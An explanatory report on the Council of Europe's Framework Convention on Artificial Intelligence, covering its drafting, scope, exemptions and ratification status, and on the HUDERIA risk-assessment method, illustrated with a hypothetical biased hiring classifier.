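# The Council of Europe's AI convention and the HUDERIA risk assessment

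## The treaty: how it was made, whom it binds and where it stands

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is an international treaty. States that join it commit to keeping AI systems, from design to retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024) opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It was still not in force two years later.

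The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg. It is older than the European Union and separate from it. Its members include all 27 EU states, as well as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Ukraine. Unlike the EU, which can pass laws that bind companies and public bodies directly, the Council of Europe mostly writes treaties, and each state decides whether to join them. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which people can enforce against their governments before the European Court of Human Rights.

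A state joins a treaty of this kind in two steps. Its government first signs, which shows support but does not yet commit the state to the treaty's obligations. The state then ratifies, usually after its parliament has agreed, by depositing a formal document accepting those obligations. Only a state (or the EU) that has ratified becomes a Party, and its obligations start only when the treaty has entered into force.

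The Convention is a framework convention, a form the Council of Europe rarely uses. The legal scholar Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves states a good deal of room in carrying them out, whereas an ordinary convention imposes fairly concrete duties and gives rights to people or companies. To help states with one of the Convention's looser duties, the committee that drafted it also adopted HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

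### Drafting, 2019–2024

In September 2019 the Committee of Ministers, in which the member states' governments sit, set up an Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence to examine whether a treaty was feasible. The ad hoc committee's study of December 2020 proposed a framework convention as one option. Stoyanova reports that the study gave three arguments for this option: detailed legal duties might be premature, states would be readier to accept looser ones, and rigid rules might hold back innovation. A paper on the possible elements of a treaty followed in December 2021, and the ministers then assigned the negotiation to a new body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence.

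The ministers wanted the treaty to reach beyond Europe, so they let non-member states join the negotiations. The explanatory report on the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) lists eleven: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The European Commission negotiated for the EU. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers, but not in all of the work. A drafting group met in confidence alongside the plenary sessions, and Stoyanova cites a press report that the United States had secured the exclusion of non-governmental organisations from the drafting.

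The negotiators published four drafts but not the positions of individual states. When Stoyanova asked for the preparatory documents in 2025, the secretariat replied that they were not open to the public. The committee settled the text in March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024.

### What a Party must do

The Convention defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect a physical or virtual environment. The drafters took this definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which had revised its own in November 2023. The definition excludes simpler software that only follows rules written by people.

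Articles 4 and 5 contain the general duties: to keep AI consistent with human rights obligations, and to protect democratic processes and the rule of law. Articles 7 to 13 then list principles that each Party must build into its own approach to AI:

- respect for human dignity and individual autonomy
- transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-generated content
- accountability for adverse impacts
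- equality and non-discrimination
- privacy and the protection of personal data
- reliability
- safe innovation, meaning test environments under official supervision

The wording is strongest for the first five principles, on which a Party "shall adopt or maintain" measures. On reliability it must act "as appropriate", and on test environments it is only called on to act. Article 10, on equality, covers the ban on discrimination and also commits Parties to work to overcome existing inequalities.

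These articles require each Party to "adopt or maintain" measures. According to the explanatory report, a Party may comply through laws it already has, such as a data protection statute, and also through administrative measures, non-binding guidance or the case law of its courts. A state with well-developed law could therefore conclude that it doesn't need to pass any new laws.

The Convention is meant to make states apply their existing human rights obligations to a new technology. Its drafters write that no provision "is intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations". What Article 4 requires will therefore differ somewhat from one Party to the next, because it depends on which human rights treaties each has already joined. Canada, for instance, would not become bound by the European Convention on Human Rights by ratifying this one.

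Articles 14 and 15, on remedies and safeguards, come closest to something a person could use. If a welfare office refuses a benefit after an AI system has scored the applicant as a likely fraudster, the state must make sure that the system is documented, that the applicant can get enough information to contest the refusal, and that she can complain to a competent authority. But the duty to document covers only systems that could "significantly affect human rights", and the duty to inform covers only decisions that the system made or "substantially informed". The explanatory report lets each Party decide what both phrases mean. Stoyanova objects that human rights law has no such threshold and offers a remedy for minor interferences as well as grave ones, with stronger procedures for the grave ones.

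Article 15 also requires parties to "seek to ensure", "as appropriate for the context", that people are told when they are interacting with an AI system and not a human. A chatbot on a government website would probably call for such a notice, but a police operation would not if the notice would defeat its purpose.

Earlier drafts gave people firmer rights. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) included a right to know that one is interacting with an AI system, with the option of dealing with a human instead where appropriate. It also included a right to human review of decisions that an AI system made or substantially informed. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) kept both rights. The final treaty reduces the right to know to a notice that states try to provide, and it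 omits the option of a human. Human review appears only in the explanatory report, as an example of a safeguard.

### Whose use of AI it covers

The Convention binds states and places no duty directly on companies. Article 3 sets out whose use of AI a state is responsible for, and to what extent.

The whole treaty applies to public authorities at every level, from ministries to municipalities. It also applies to private actors working on an authority's behalf, so a city's benefit decisions are still covered if it contracts them out.

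For all other private actors, a Party must "address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the treaty's object and purpose. It can either apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI (which include Articles 4 to 16) to these actors or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may change the declaration at any time. The duty is binding, but the explanatory report states that it does not necessarily require legislation and that voluntary measures may be enough.

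The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a government record of the treaty, reproduces two declarations that show the difference. Norway declared on signing that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" and did not name any. Take a private employer that screens job applicants with AI. If both states ratify on these terms, Norway will owe the treaty's principles and remedies in respect of that employer, while Ukraine will owe measures of some kind. (The EU has made a declaration too, which refers to its own AI Act.)

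Stoyanova finds the two choices hard to tell apart, because a Party can carry out either through legislation, administrative practice or softer measures. That seems right about the means, but the standards differ. Other Parties could judge Norway's record on private companies against specific articles, and Ukraine's only against the treaty's general purpose.

This compromise came late. The Zero Draft covered AI "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published that December contained three rival versions of the scope article. One covered all actors alike, and another provided only for "appropriate steps" on private entities. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, welcomed the finished draft but recalled that it had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors. According to Digital Watch's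 *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, the assembly urged member states to apply the treaty fully to private actors when they ratify. Norway has chosen to do so.

Article 3 also contains three exemptions, and they differ in width.

The treaty does not cover national defence. The drafters took the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. Military AI is still subject to other international law.

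Under a looser exemption for **national security**, a Party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, "with the understanding that" they comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The treaty still covers ordinary police work as long as national security is not at stake, and dual-use systems when they are used for purposes other than national security.

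The treaty exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A hospital trial on real patients could well fall outside this exemption. Once a system goes into use, both the system and its design must in principle comply with the treaty.

ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) presents a joint statement in which civil society groups called for no blanket exemptions for defence or national security. The Zero Draft already had a defence exemption, but its scope article had none for national security. By December 2023 there were four proposed versions of a national security exemption. Three of them referred to "essential" national security interests and allowed the exemption only "if" the activity complied with international law. The final text drops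 "essential" and replaces the condition with an understanding that the activity complies. How much these changes matter in practice will depend on who checks compliance.

### Supervision

The Parties will mostly check one another's compliance. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each must report to the Conference of the Parties, a body of state representatives, on what it has done about public and private actors under Article 3. The Conference can discuss problems and recommend how to interpret the treaty. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but according to the explanatory report, Parties are expected to take them into account in good faith. The Conference has no fixed schedule. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes it when necessary, or when a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers asks.

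Article 26 requires each Party to have at least one domestic oversight mechanism that works independently and impartially, with adequate powers, expertise and resources. This could be an existing data protection authority or equality body, or a unit inside a government department if it keeps "a sufficient degree of distance" from the executive and legislative actors concerned. Stoyanova notes that the drafters do not ask for the same distance from private companies, and that Article 26 does not link these bodies to the remedies in Articles 14 and 15. The Zero Draft had provided for national supervisory authorities whose procedures, on her reading, could have led to a ban on a system.

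The Convention has no court of its own and imposes no fines. If two Parties disagree about its meaning, Article 29 requires them to negotiate or use other peaceful means to settle the dispute. The Convention also creates no international body to hear complaints from people harmed by AI systems. They have to rely on domestic remedies or, if they live in a Council of Europe state, on a claim under the European Convention on Human Rights.

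The new treaty may come to matter through that last route. The European Court of Human Rights regularly draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, and Stoyanova thinks the new treaty's principles, such as dignity and transparency, could guide it. This is still a prediction, because when she wrote in 2025 the Court had not yet ruled on harm from an AI system. Its nearest cases concerned mass surveillance and facial recognition.

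### Did the negotiators give too much away?

Stoyanova compared the published drafts and concludes that negotiation lowered the level of protection. She sees the July 2023 draft as the turning point. It deleted the terms "AI provider", "AI user" and "AI subject", along with the direct coverage of private actors and most of the specific rights of people affected by AI.

Her best example concerns the public sector. Under the Zero Draft, any public use of AI needed a legal basis and a prior assessment of whether it was necessary and proportionate. Human rights law applies these tests to an interference with a right, so the draft in effect treated any public use of AI as an interference. The revised draft applied similar tests only where an AI system substantially informed a decision and an interference resulted. The final treaty has no such rule and refers to systems with "the potential to interfere"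 with human rights. It also omits two articles that were in the December 2023 draft, one on preserving health and one on protecting whistleblowers, which was in brackets because the negotiators had not agreed on it.

The Zero Draft was a proposal by the committee's chair, and the revised version carried a disclaimer saying the same. The comparison therefore shows how far the treaty fell short of what the chair first proposed. It cannot show that states went back on something they had agreed to, or which states pushed for the cuts, because the record of their positions remains closed.

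A second complaint, which does not depend on the drafts, is that Article 4 does not clarify existing human rights law. The feasibility study of 2020 had named the vagueness of that law as a gap for the treaty to fill. The treaty could have done so by spelling out, say, that the right to a fair trial includes a right to challenge evidence obtained with AI. Article 4 instead refers states back to their existing obligations, and scholars disagree about whether human rights law can cope with the harms of AI. Stoyanova cites Teo and Liu among those who doubt that it can, and McGregor, Murray and Ng among those who think that it can. Civil society groups raised a related concern in a July 2023 statement, published by Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), which warned against recasting rights from other conventions as "mere principles".

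The reply is that the treaty had to be loose to attract a wide membership. The feasibility study had argued this before the negotiation began, and Stoyanova does not think that abstract obligations are necessarily weak. Five of the eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiation have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. It is impossible to say whether they would have refused a stricter text. But signing requires little of a government, and the looser terms will have been worthwhile only if states go on to ratify.

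### Signatures and ratifications

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the convention, of which only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The other signatories are fifteen Council of Europe member states and five non-member states. Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the day the convention opened for signature, and Switzerland signed in March 2025, but none of the four had ratified it.

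The convention still gains new signatories every few months. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, a log of changes to the record, lists eight more between February 2025 and June 2026, from Liechtenstein to Albania.

The Convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU has ratified, but its ratification counts only towards the five because it is not a member state. Four more are needed, including at least three from member states, none of which has ratified yet. No EU country is on the list of signatories, so for now the three would have to come from the fifteen member states that have signed, most of which are small.

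Nobody had ratified the treaty by November 2025, so the websites that report it entered into force that month are wrong. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after three full months have passed since the last required ratification. Even if all four missing ratifications had arrived on 23 October 2026, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

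## How a HUDERIA assessment works

Article 16 of the Convention requires each Party to adopt or maintain measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures should be "graduated and differentiated, as appropriate", so a spam filter need not get the scrutiny of a system that allocates benefits. Paragraph 2 contains seven requirements. The measures must:

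- take account of an AI system's context and intended use
- take account of how severe and how probable its impacts are
- consider, where appropriate, the views of those concerned, especially people whose rights the system may affect
- apply repeatedly throughout the system's life
- include monitoring for risks and adverse impacts
- include documentation of the risks, the impacts and the approach to managing them
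- require, where appropriate, testing before first use and after significant changes

Under paragraph 3, each Party must also have measures that seek to deal adequately with adverse impacts, and its records of those impacts should inform its risk management.

Article 16 does not prescribe a procedure, so it leaves open how a ministry should judge severity or whose views a company should seek. HUDERIA is one procedure they could use.

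### Legal status and history

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), which collects the parts adopted so far, describes HUDERIA as "stand-alone, non-legally binding guidance", so no state or company has to use it. A Party can meet Article 16 with another method, and using HUDERIA does not release it from any of the article's requirements. The document adds that HUDERIA is not intended as an aid to interpreting the Convention and is "not a means for implementing" it. The committee in charge of HUDERIA was less careful in a comment on local authorities' use of AI, where it called part of HUDERIA its "principal operational instrument for giving effect to" the Convention (Council of Europe, 2026). The disclaimer is the formal position, but the comment probably reflects what the committee hopes for.

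HUDERIA began as a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, commissioned by the ad hoc committee that studied whether a treaty was feasible. The proposal, *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), contains more than 300 pages of questions, scoring rules and templates meant to help organisations comply with a binding law on AI.

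The Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted a far shorter text, the HUDERIA Methodology, on 28 November 2024, and the Committee of Ministers approved it on 26 February 2025. The Methodology describes the steps of an assessment in general terms. According to the footnotes of the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), the supporting materials, known as the HUDERIA Model, would follow in 2025. The committee adopted only one part of them that year, the COBRA resources, on 5 November. These are a set of questions and examples for the first element of the method. The published edition dates the ministers' approval of these resources to 25 February 2026, but the decision, in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), records only that they "took note of" them.

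The April 2026 edition promised two more parts within the year, one with resources for consulting stakeholders and one with guidance on who is responsible for what. A new committee has taken over the work. In April, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), the committee asked for a revised version of the stakeholder text and for a draft of the guidance on roles that it could adopt at its meeting of 21–23 October. The Council of Europe had set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for both. As far as the public record shows, neither had appeared by early December.

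### COBRA: deciding how far to look

HUDERIA has four elements: context-based risk analysis (COBRA), stakeholder engagement, risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan. Organisations may change the order or use only some of them.

The COBRA resources mention a regional employment agency that uses a machine-learning classifier to filter and rank about 10,000 applicants a year for short-term public-sector contracts. They describe it in one sentence, as an example of a system that affects a moderate number of people. The same example can show how the method works, but the error rates and decisions that follow are hypothetical.

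The agency's team, which should include technical and non-technical people, starts with **scoping**. It writes down what the classifier is for, what data it uses, how much people intervene in its decisions, who it could affect and who is responsible for each stage.

The team then looks for **risk factors**, which are features of a system or its setting that are associated with a higher chance of harm but don't necessarily cause it. HUDERIA sorts them by whether they arise in the system's application, its design and development, or its deployment. The agency might find that its past hiring decisions, from which the classifier learned, favoured the ethnic majority. It might also find that its staff have no training in questioning the classifier's output.

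In the **mapping** step, the team links these findings to the 17 interests that HUDERIA lists as open to harm, one of which concerns discrimination. For each possible impact, the team notes who would suffer and makes a first estimate of severity and probability. Suppose the agency tests the classifier on last year's 10,000 applications before putting it into use, and experienced recruiters recheck every rejection. They find that the classifier would have wrongly rejected 150 of the 1,000 minority applicants and 450 of the 9,000 others.

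COBRA ends with **triage**. If the team finds that the system is unlikely to affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, or that any impact would be insignificant or improbable, it can stop there. It can also stop if it decides to abandon the system as incompatible with human rights. Serious potential impacts may justify the rest of the method. Triage is meant to spare low-risk systems an onerous process, and the Council of Europe lets the authorities or the project team decide how to set the threshold.

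Triage includes a set of "zero questions", which help a team judge whether the benefits of building or using the system outweigh its risks. They cover:

- whether existing technology or processes would solve the problem better
- how far the system will meet the organisation's needs
- how evenly its impacts will fall on different groups
- whether the data are good and representative enough
- whether the organisation has the staff and money to manage the risks
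- how someone could misuse the system, including by putting it to a new purpose

On the first question, the drafters suggest looking at the marginal risk, meaning the harm the AI system would add to the present situation. For the agency, this means finding out how its clerks perform without the classifier. If they already wrongly reject minority applicants at the same rate as the classifier, it adds little harm. If they treat both groups alike, the classifier would cause the whole disparity. The comparison is useful, but a team could use an unfair status quo to excuse an unfair system.

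The classifier does badly on the third question. But no single answer rules a system out, and a team has to weigh the answers together. The agency decides that the disparity is serious but might be fixable, so it postpones the launch and moves on to the other elements.

### Stakeholder engagement

Next, the team can choose to consult the people the system could affect. The extent of this consultation should depend on the COBRA results.

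The process has five steps. The team identifies the groups concerned, paying particular attention to those who face disproportionate risk, are especially vulnerable or have little influence over the system. It then considers how its members' own backgrounds might limit what they notice. After that it sets objectives, chooses a consultation method and carries out the consultation. At the agency, a team of permanent employees might not realise how much a three-month contract matters to someone who has been out of work for a year, but rejected applicants could tell them.

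The team may consider its time and resources when choosing a form of engagement. HUDERIA recommends inclusive consultation and, "where appropriate", publication of the findings. The more detailed guidance on whom to consult and how is still missing.

### Severity and probability

In the risk and impact assessment, the team works out how each harm could occur and then judges it on four variables, the first three of which make up severity.

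- **Scale** is the seriousness of the harm, including whether some people would suffer it more acutely than others.
- **Scope** is the number of people affected and the time over which the effects last.
- **Reversibility** is how far it is possible to return people to the situation they were in before the harm, or an equivalent one, and how much effort this would take.
- **Probability** is the likelihood that the harm will occur.

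When judging scope, the team should also consider exposure, the proportion of a group that the system harms. For the agency, head count and exposure point in opposite directions:

| Group | Applicants | Wrongly rejected | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| Others | 9,000 | 450 | 5% |
| All | 10,000 | 600 | 6% |

The majority group has three times as many wrongful rejections, but a minority applicant is three times as likely to be wrongly rejected. If the classifier had treated minority applicants as it treated the others, it would have wrongly rejected 50 of them instead of 150, so the disparity accounts for 100 cases. A team that looked only at the total would see an error rate of 6% and could miss the discrimination. The total also matters, because all 600 wrongly rejected applicants lose a fair chance at a job.

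The scale of the harm is greater for an applicant who urgently needs the income than for one with two other offers. A rejection is easy to reverse if it comes to light before the agency has filled the post. Six months later, the contract may be over, and the agency can offer only another chance or money. The probability of harm is high because, based on the trial, the classifier will almost certainly reject some applicants wrongly unless someone changes it.

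Probability and exposure are easy to confuse. The chance that the classifier will harm at least one minority applicant is close to 100%, but the chance that it will harm any given minority applicant is 15%. Leslie and colleagues define likelihood as only the probability that the harm occurs, and note that an earlier method for assessing human rights impacts also included exposure. A team that enters 15% as the probability and also counts exposure under scope counts the same fact twice.

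### Mitigation and review

The team now decides what to do about each harm and in what order. HUDERIA ranks the options from most to least preferred: avoid, mitigate, restore, compensate. The first two matter most before launch. The agency could avoid the harm by using the classifier only to check that applications are complete and leaving all rejections to staff. It could mitigate the harm by retraining the classifier on better data or having staff review its rejections. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact*, a news report on the Methodology, gives similar remedies for a biased recruitment system, namely adjusting the algorithm or adding human controls.

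These two remedies do different things. Suppose human reviewers catch two-thirds of the wrongful rejections in each group. The total falls from 600 to 200, but 50 minority applicants (5%) and 150 others (1.7%) are still wrongly rejected, so the minority applicants' risk is still three times as high. The agency can close the gap only by finding out why the classifier makes more mistakes about minority applicants, or by reviewing their rejections more thoroughly. It must also consider its legal obligations, because equality law may forbid the remaining disparity however well the agency scores on everything else.

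If the agency launches the classifier and finds more mistakes, it can restore applicants' chances by reopening their cases before it fills the posts, or compensate them if the posts are already filled. It may need to fix the classifier at the same time. The plan should assign these tasks to particular people and, where appropriate, tell applicants how to seek a remedy. The team can also return to the zero questions at this point. If retraining has failed and a full human review costs more than the classifier saves, the agency may have no reason to keep using it.

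HUDERIA calls for the assessment to continue after launch through **iterative review**, in which the team monitors the system and revisits its earlier judgements until the system is retired. Those judgements could become outdated if the agency retrains the classifier or extends it to permanent posts, or if the law changes. Applicants might also start to write their CVs differently, so that the CVs no longer resemble the classifier's training data. HUDERIA sets no interval for these reviews, but suggests more frequent ones where conditions change quickly.

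### Would two teams reach the same result?

Two teams assessing the same system might well reach different conclusions, because HUDERIA has no fixed formula for combining the four variables and no threshold at which a risk becomes unacceptable. A team may use numbers, a matrix or qualitative judgement. One team might treat any threefold gap between groups as serious and carry out the full assessment. Another might see short contracts and a 6% error rate and stop at triage. The second team would have neglected the questions about vulnerable groups, but it would not have broken any rule, since the whole method is optional.

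The 2021 proposal was more definite. For the initial analysis, Leslie and colleagues gave each potential harm a Risk Index Number:

risk index = gravity (1 to 4) + people affected (0.5 to 2) + likelihood (1 to 4)

A score of 5 or less meant low risk, 5.5 to 6 moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 high, and 8 or more very high. The highest score among a system's harms determined how thorough the rest of the process should be. The score for people affected was 0.5 for up to 10,000 people, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to one million, and 2 above that. One step up in gravity therefore raised the score by as much as a roughly hundredfold increase in the number of people affected. The score excluded reversibility, which was left for the full assessment that followed.

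For the agency, the formula starts with a gravity of 3, the rating for discrimination in the proposal's sample report. Adding 0.5 for 10,000 applicants and 4 for a very likely harm gives 7.5, a high risk. But the proposal's count includes everyone the system will affect over time. In the classifier's second year, the total will exceed 10,000 applicants, which raises the score to 8, a very high risk. A team that thought the harm temporary might rate its gravity at 2 and its likelihood at 3, which with the original 0.5 for applicants gives 5.5, a moderate risk.

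The score also doesn't reflect the main problem in this case, the unequal effects on the two groups of applicants. Both groups are below 10,000, so each adds the same 0.5, whether the classifier wrongly rejects 5% of its members or 15%. The proposal addresses unequal effects elsewhere, through a separate question that flags vulnerable groups and questions about exposure in the full assessment. It also misapplies its own scale by describing a serious, likely harm to up to 10,000 people as high risk, although the score of 5.5 falls in the moderate band.

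A formula would have shown where teams disagreed, since anyone could see that one team had scored gravity 3 and another 2, but it would not have made them agree. The adopted method doesn't require teams to make such differences visible. It also gives probability a larger role in the full assessment. Leslie and colleagues, following UN guidance on business and human rights, wanted severity to determine priorities at that stage, with probability at most a secondary concern. Under HUDERIA, a team that must set priorities weighs the two together, so a grave but improbable harm may rank lower than it would have under the earlier proposal.

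There are good reasons for some of this freedom. The drafters wanted a method that would suit many technologies and legal systems and work alongside existing standards for managing AI risk, so that an organisation already following one of those standards can borrow parts of HUDERIA without starting again. Numbers can also give a false sense of precision. Even Leslie and colleagues stress that their scores are ordinal, which means they rank harms without measuring them, and that no quantified cost-benefit analysis can capture risks to human rights.

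### Who checks the assessment?

Data & Society, an American research institute, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) raised a different objection while HUDERIA was still being planned. Their *Recommendations for Assessing AI Impacts to Human Rights* starts from a definition of accountability in which those who build or use a system must explain themselves to an outside body, a "forum", that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. An assessment that stays inside the organisation doesn't meet this definition, however careful it is. A company could even use such an assessment to legitimise a system it had already decided to launch.

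The two organisations identified ten components of an impact assessment. HUDERIA covers some of these matters, such as methods, timing and the choice of impacts. Their most demanding recommendations concern who has power over the result. They wanted assessments to be required by law and reviewed by a public body that could demand changes. They recommended that assessors be independent and have access to training data, that results go into public registers, and that civil society groups be able to contest them. They also wanted marginalised groups to have real decision-making power, possibly including a veto, and affected people or their representatives to determine how severe an impact is.

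HUDERIA does not require outside review, and it only suggests consultation and publication. An agency may assess its own classifier, decide for itself how severe the harm is and leave the report unpublished. A non-binding text could hardly have imposed such duties, but the drafters could have recommended outside review, and a state that adopts HUDERIA can still add it. The case for flexibility is much weaker for these duties than for scoring methods. An agency and a hospital may need different ways of scoring risk, but both could publish and explain their scores.

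Data & Society and ECNL also asked how triage can work when no one knows a system's risks before assessing them. COBRA is a reasonable answer because it gives every system a quick first look and reserves the full assessment for those that seem to need it. But the team that takes the first look usually stands to gain from a short process.

### Trials in practice

Ukraine has done the most to try HUDERIA on real products. *From Treaty to Practice*, by Leslie and Klymchuk, describes a 2024–2025 pilot that included a video analytics platform, a career-planning tool and software that fills in doctors' reports. Each company worked with a mentor who focused on law. The participants asked for basic training in human rights, help checking compliance with the EU AI Act at the same time, and more concrete examples of how to judge severity for different groups. The last request suggests that companies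 found it hard to judge severity, the method's central concept, without a scale.

Leslie and Klymchuk call the pilot a success, but Leslie led the 2021 proposal and Klymchuk advises the Ukrainian government, so their evaluation is not independent. They do not report which risks the companies found, whether any company changed or dropped a product, or whether different assessors agreed. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025) mentions another pilot, in Bucharest in September 2025, but this was a training workshop built around a cybercrime scenario. No published trial has tested whether HUDERIA prevents harm or gives consistent results.

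More evidence may come from Ukraine's sandbox, a government scheme in which start-ups test AI products with expert advice. The sandbox has offered HUDERIA assessments since August 2025. The project team will send the cabinet a comprehensive report by the end of 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *One year after the adoption of the Sandbox resolution*. The report may contain little about individual assessments, because the ministry promised the companies in *Free audit and consultations for innovative startups* to keep the risks identified in their products confidential.

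## The risks that the treaty and HUDERIA name

The Convention lists only a few risks, mostly in its preamble, the opening part that explains the treaty's aims and imposes no duties. The signatories express concern that AI may undermine human dignity and individual autonomy, and that it may create or worsen inequalities, including those that women and people in vulnerable situations face. They oppose its use for repression through unlawful surveillance and censorship. They also mention wider risks to health, the environment and employment. The articles contain little about these wider risks, although Article 19 requires Parties to seek public discussion of important questions about AI, including its economic and environmental implications.

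Article 5 is binding and deals with harm to the political system. Parties must take measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, the separation of powers, judicial independence or access to justice. They must also seek to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. The words "seek to" make these duties weaker than the one in Article 4, which uses "to ensure".

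The Council of Europe's explanatory report acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of "democratic institutions and processes". It instead lists features that Parties may wish to protect, such as oversight of the executive, independent media, free elections and the rights of political minorities. AI could damage these if people used it to spread disinformation, influence court rulings or carry out illegal surveillance that deters others from protesting. The underlying idea is that democracy depends on people being able to form opinions, act on them and affect decisions made on their behalf.

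### The 17 areas of concern

HUDERIA has a much fuller list. Its COBRA resources cover 17 areas of concern, each with examples of AI-related risks and references to the human rights treaties that may apply. The table gives one example from each area.

| | Area of concern | Example of a risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical and mental integrity, human dignity | A system manipulates its users |
| 2 | Physical liberty and security, movement, residence | Police arrest someone because of a false inference |
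| 3 | Justice and its administration | A court relies on a tool that uses flawed data |
| 4 | Privacy and data protection | A system re-identifies people in anonymised data |
| 5 | Equality and non-discrimination | Training data encode historical inequalities |
| 6 | Thought, conscience, religion, belief | A system profiles people by religion |
| 7 | Opinions, expression, information | A biased algorithm selects what people read |
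| 8 | Peaceful assembly and association | Surveillance deters people from attending a meeting |
| 9 | Property | A flawed algorithm decides on loans |
| 10 | Education | An algorithm grades students unfairly |
| 11 | Arts, sciences, culture, language | Researchers rely on inaccurate AI output |
| 12 | Labour and employment | An employer tracks its workers constantly |
| 13 | Health, healthcare, social security | An authority wrongly denies benefits |
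| 14 | Children | A video platform recommends harmful content |
| 15 | Environment | Training a large model causes carbon emissions |
| 16 | Democracy | A system spreads disinformation |
| 17 | Rule of law | An opaque system weakens oversight of the executive |

The areas overlap. The employment agency's classifier, for instance, belongs under both 5 and 12. The drafters consider equality relevant to all the other areas, and they distinguish bias from discrimination. Bias is an unfairly skewed output. It is likely to lead to discrimination if it relates to a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, and someone acts on it. If the classifier ranked minority applicants too low in a trial, it would not discriminate against anyone until staff used the ranking to reject people. PACE's equality committee has warned that AI can make discrimination "more systematic, faster, less visible and more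 difficult to challenge". A biased classifier can affect all 10,000 applicants, not just those a single prejudiced recruiter sees.

Risks to democracy and the rule of law are harder to assess because the harm falls on a whole society, and perhaps no single person can show a loss. For democracy, the drafters are concerned about deception, manipulation, and intimidation or behavioural control, whether local, national or global. They do not define these terms, but examples show how they differ. A chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling date deceives them. A news feed that identifies anxious voters and shows them only alarming stories manipulates them, even if every story is true. Cameras that identify everyone at a rally may intimidate people into staying at home, even if nobody looks at the footage. A team that checked only for false content would catch the chatbot and miss the other two.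 The drafters also mention algorithms that screen political candidates or suppress speech on public policy.

HUDERIA defines the rule of law as the principle that everyone, including the state, is accountable to public laws that authorities enforce equally and independent courts apply. The drafters see risks to the separation of powers, to access to justice and to the bodies that hold officials to account. If a justice ministry supplies the software that assigns cases to judges, and the judges cannot see how it works, the ministry might be able to influence who hears a case against the government. Access to justice suffers if a litigant cannot find out how a tool assessed her evidence. An anti-corruption agency will struggle to investigate a suspicious contract if officials can blame the award on a system that nobody can inspect.

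HUDERIA suggests different priorities for different areas when a team combines severity and probability into a level of risk. For human rights, the team may consider both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many. For democracy and the rule of law, HUDERIA mentions only widespread and long-lasting effects. A team that followed this closely might underrate a narrow but decisive harm, such as interference in one constitutional case.

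To help teams find the relevant areas, another table links them to 35 domains, such as border control and financial services. The entry for police work, for example, lists 11 areas. But the table has some odd gaps:

- Energy management leads only to equality and not to the environment.
- Vehicle manufacturing does not lead to physical integrity, so a maker of self-driving cars would find no reference to the area that covers injuries.
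- None of the 16 private-sector domains leads to democracy or the rule of law. Media platforms do have a link to democracy in another part of the table, but a social media company that looked under "communication services" would miss it.

The drafters call the table non-exhaustive, and a team should use it only as a starting point.

### Risk factors

A risk factor can be present without causing harm. A hospital with poorly trained operators might be lucky and go years without injuring a patient.

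The COBRA resources contain 34 risk factors: 10 in the application context, 16 in design and development, and 8 in deployment. Each has one or more questions with an explanation, and some include an example.

One of the best-known risks is **inherited bias**. The employment agency's classifier, for example, learned from hiring decisions that favoured the majority. **Data drift** develops later, when conditions no longer match the training data. A bank's model for predicting defaults, trained while interest rates were low, may misjudge borrowers after rates rise. HUDERIA's questions cover whether the data come from a field that could change quickly and whether the organisation regularly re-evaluates the system. A lack of regular re-evaluation is a missing safeguard, as are several other risk factors.

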